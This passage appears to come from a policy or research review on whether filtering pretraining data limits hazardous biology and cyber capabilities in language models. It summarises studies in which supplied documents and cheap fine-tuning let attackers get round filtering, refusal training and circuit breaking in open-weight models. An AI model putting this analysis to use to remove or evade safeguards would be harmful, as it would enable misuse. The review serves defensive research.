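Even in biology, the boundary between hazardous and ordinary knowledge is unclear. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) examined the internal representations of a model they had trained to refuse hazardous questions, and found that 43% of ordinary virology questions fell within the region that held 90% of the hazardous ones. They favor keeping hazardous knowledge in the model and teaching it when to refuse, because their models refused more selectively when they retained more of that knowledge. Rathi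 and Radford, however, found that models trained on filtered data learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did. Lee and colleagues' method also assumes that the developer keeps control of the model, so it cannot replace filtering in open-weight models.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but does not reliably prevent broad tendencies such as producing toxic language. Attackers need some precise knowledge, such as the details of a published flaw or the inner workings of one browser engine. But they also need to form and test hypotheses about unfamiliar code, a skill that models can learn from almost any programming material.

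Filtering would therefore probably most weaken a model's ability to use known flaws, and least weaken its ability to find vulnerabilities in unfamiliar code. Exploit development would fall in between, since it requires both specialist knowledge and general debugging skill. Anthropic tried to reduce cyber skill in Opus 4.7 and left security tasks out of Opus 5's training, but neither case tests this prediction, because Anthropic has not said that it filtered security text from either model's pretraining data.

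### Supplying the missing information

A model that lacks some knowledge can still use it if someone provides it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by asking 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of biology papers, with and without the relevant summary. The models trained on filtered data did well when they had the summary. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

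A non-expert with the summary at hand could easily answer these questions, so answering them took little more than reading comprehension. A filtered model might still fail at a long task that requires combining many documents. O'Brien and colleagues also note that someone who can search for hazardous text could read it themselves, so a model that only repeats it adds little danger.

That reassurance is weaker for security, where a model can also do the work itself. In CyberGym, for example, the agent reads a description of a flaw but must still trigger it. A security agent can also learn things it hasn't read in any document by running a program to check its guesses, as Mythos Preview did when it searched for flaws. A model can't test a biological hypothesis this way without a laboratory.

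Zhuo and colleagues go further and argue that data controls miss the main source of cyber risk, which is general reasoning and the ability to write code. Many attacks, they say, rely on working out how a system behaves rather than remembering published exploits. If so, removing examples of exploits would do little to protect software that never appeared in the training data. This is plausible for vulnerability discovery, but Zhuo and colleagues did not test it by training a filtered model, so they can't say how much of a model's reasoning about security would survive filtering.

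### Attackers who control the model

Zhuo and colleagues also argue that filtering can't stop an attacker who holds the model's parameters, because the attacker can train an open-weight model further on security tasks and run it without monitoring. An attacker who makes cheap attempts on thousands of targets can profit even if a small share succeed, while a developer's filter has to catch nearly everything. They conclude that defenders should build offensive agents themselves, confine them to closely monitored test networks, and use what they learn to repair software and train purely defensive agents.

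O'Brien and colleagues accept part of this. Their fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end GPUs, and they say an attacker who can run 100 training steps can almost certainly run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training data. Producing the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000, and dangerous biological data may be much harder to obtain than this relatively harmless substitute.

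The obstacle is probably lower for security, because public databases describe thousands of past flaws and a program can often check whether an attempt succeeded, which reduces the expert labour needed to build a dataset. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) describes how a team of seven assembled 164,269 records of agents working on tasks, 136,092 of them from security and hardware environments, and used them to train open-weight models. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge, however, that detailed records of complex real attacks are hard to obtain and that current agents make little use of specialist security tools.

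Filtering data may still be worthwhile even if attackers can eventually undo its effects. It would stop people who can download a model but can't train one, and it would delay the rest. Open-weight models already trail closed ones on cyber tests, and any further delay would give defenders with access to the best closed models more time to fix flaws. No published experiment has measured how long filtering would delay attackers from gaining cyber capabilities.

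The cost to attackers would soon fall, though. An attacker who has paid to retrain a model once can use it against thousands of targets or publish it for others. Attackers could also avoid the cost by choosing an equally capable model whose developer did not filter. Filtering therefore delays attackers only if all developers of the strongest open-weight models do it.

Closed models avoid this problem because outsiders can't retrain them freely. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can still help as a second layer of protection. If a user gets past the safeguards that block dangerous requests, a model that never learned the relevant facts is less useful to them. But filtering a closed model also takes the knowledge away from defenders who pay to use it. The removable network parts that Roland and colleagues tested could reduce this loss, because a developer could switch the security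 part on for verified defenders and off for everyone else.
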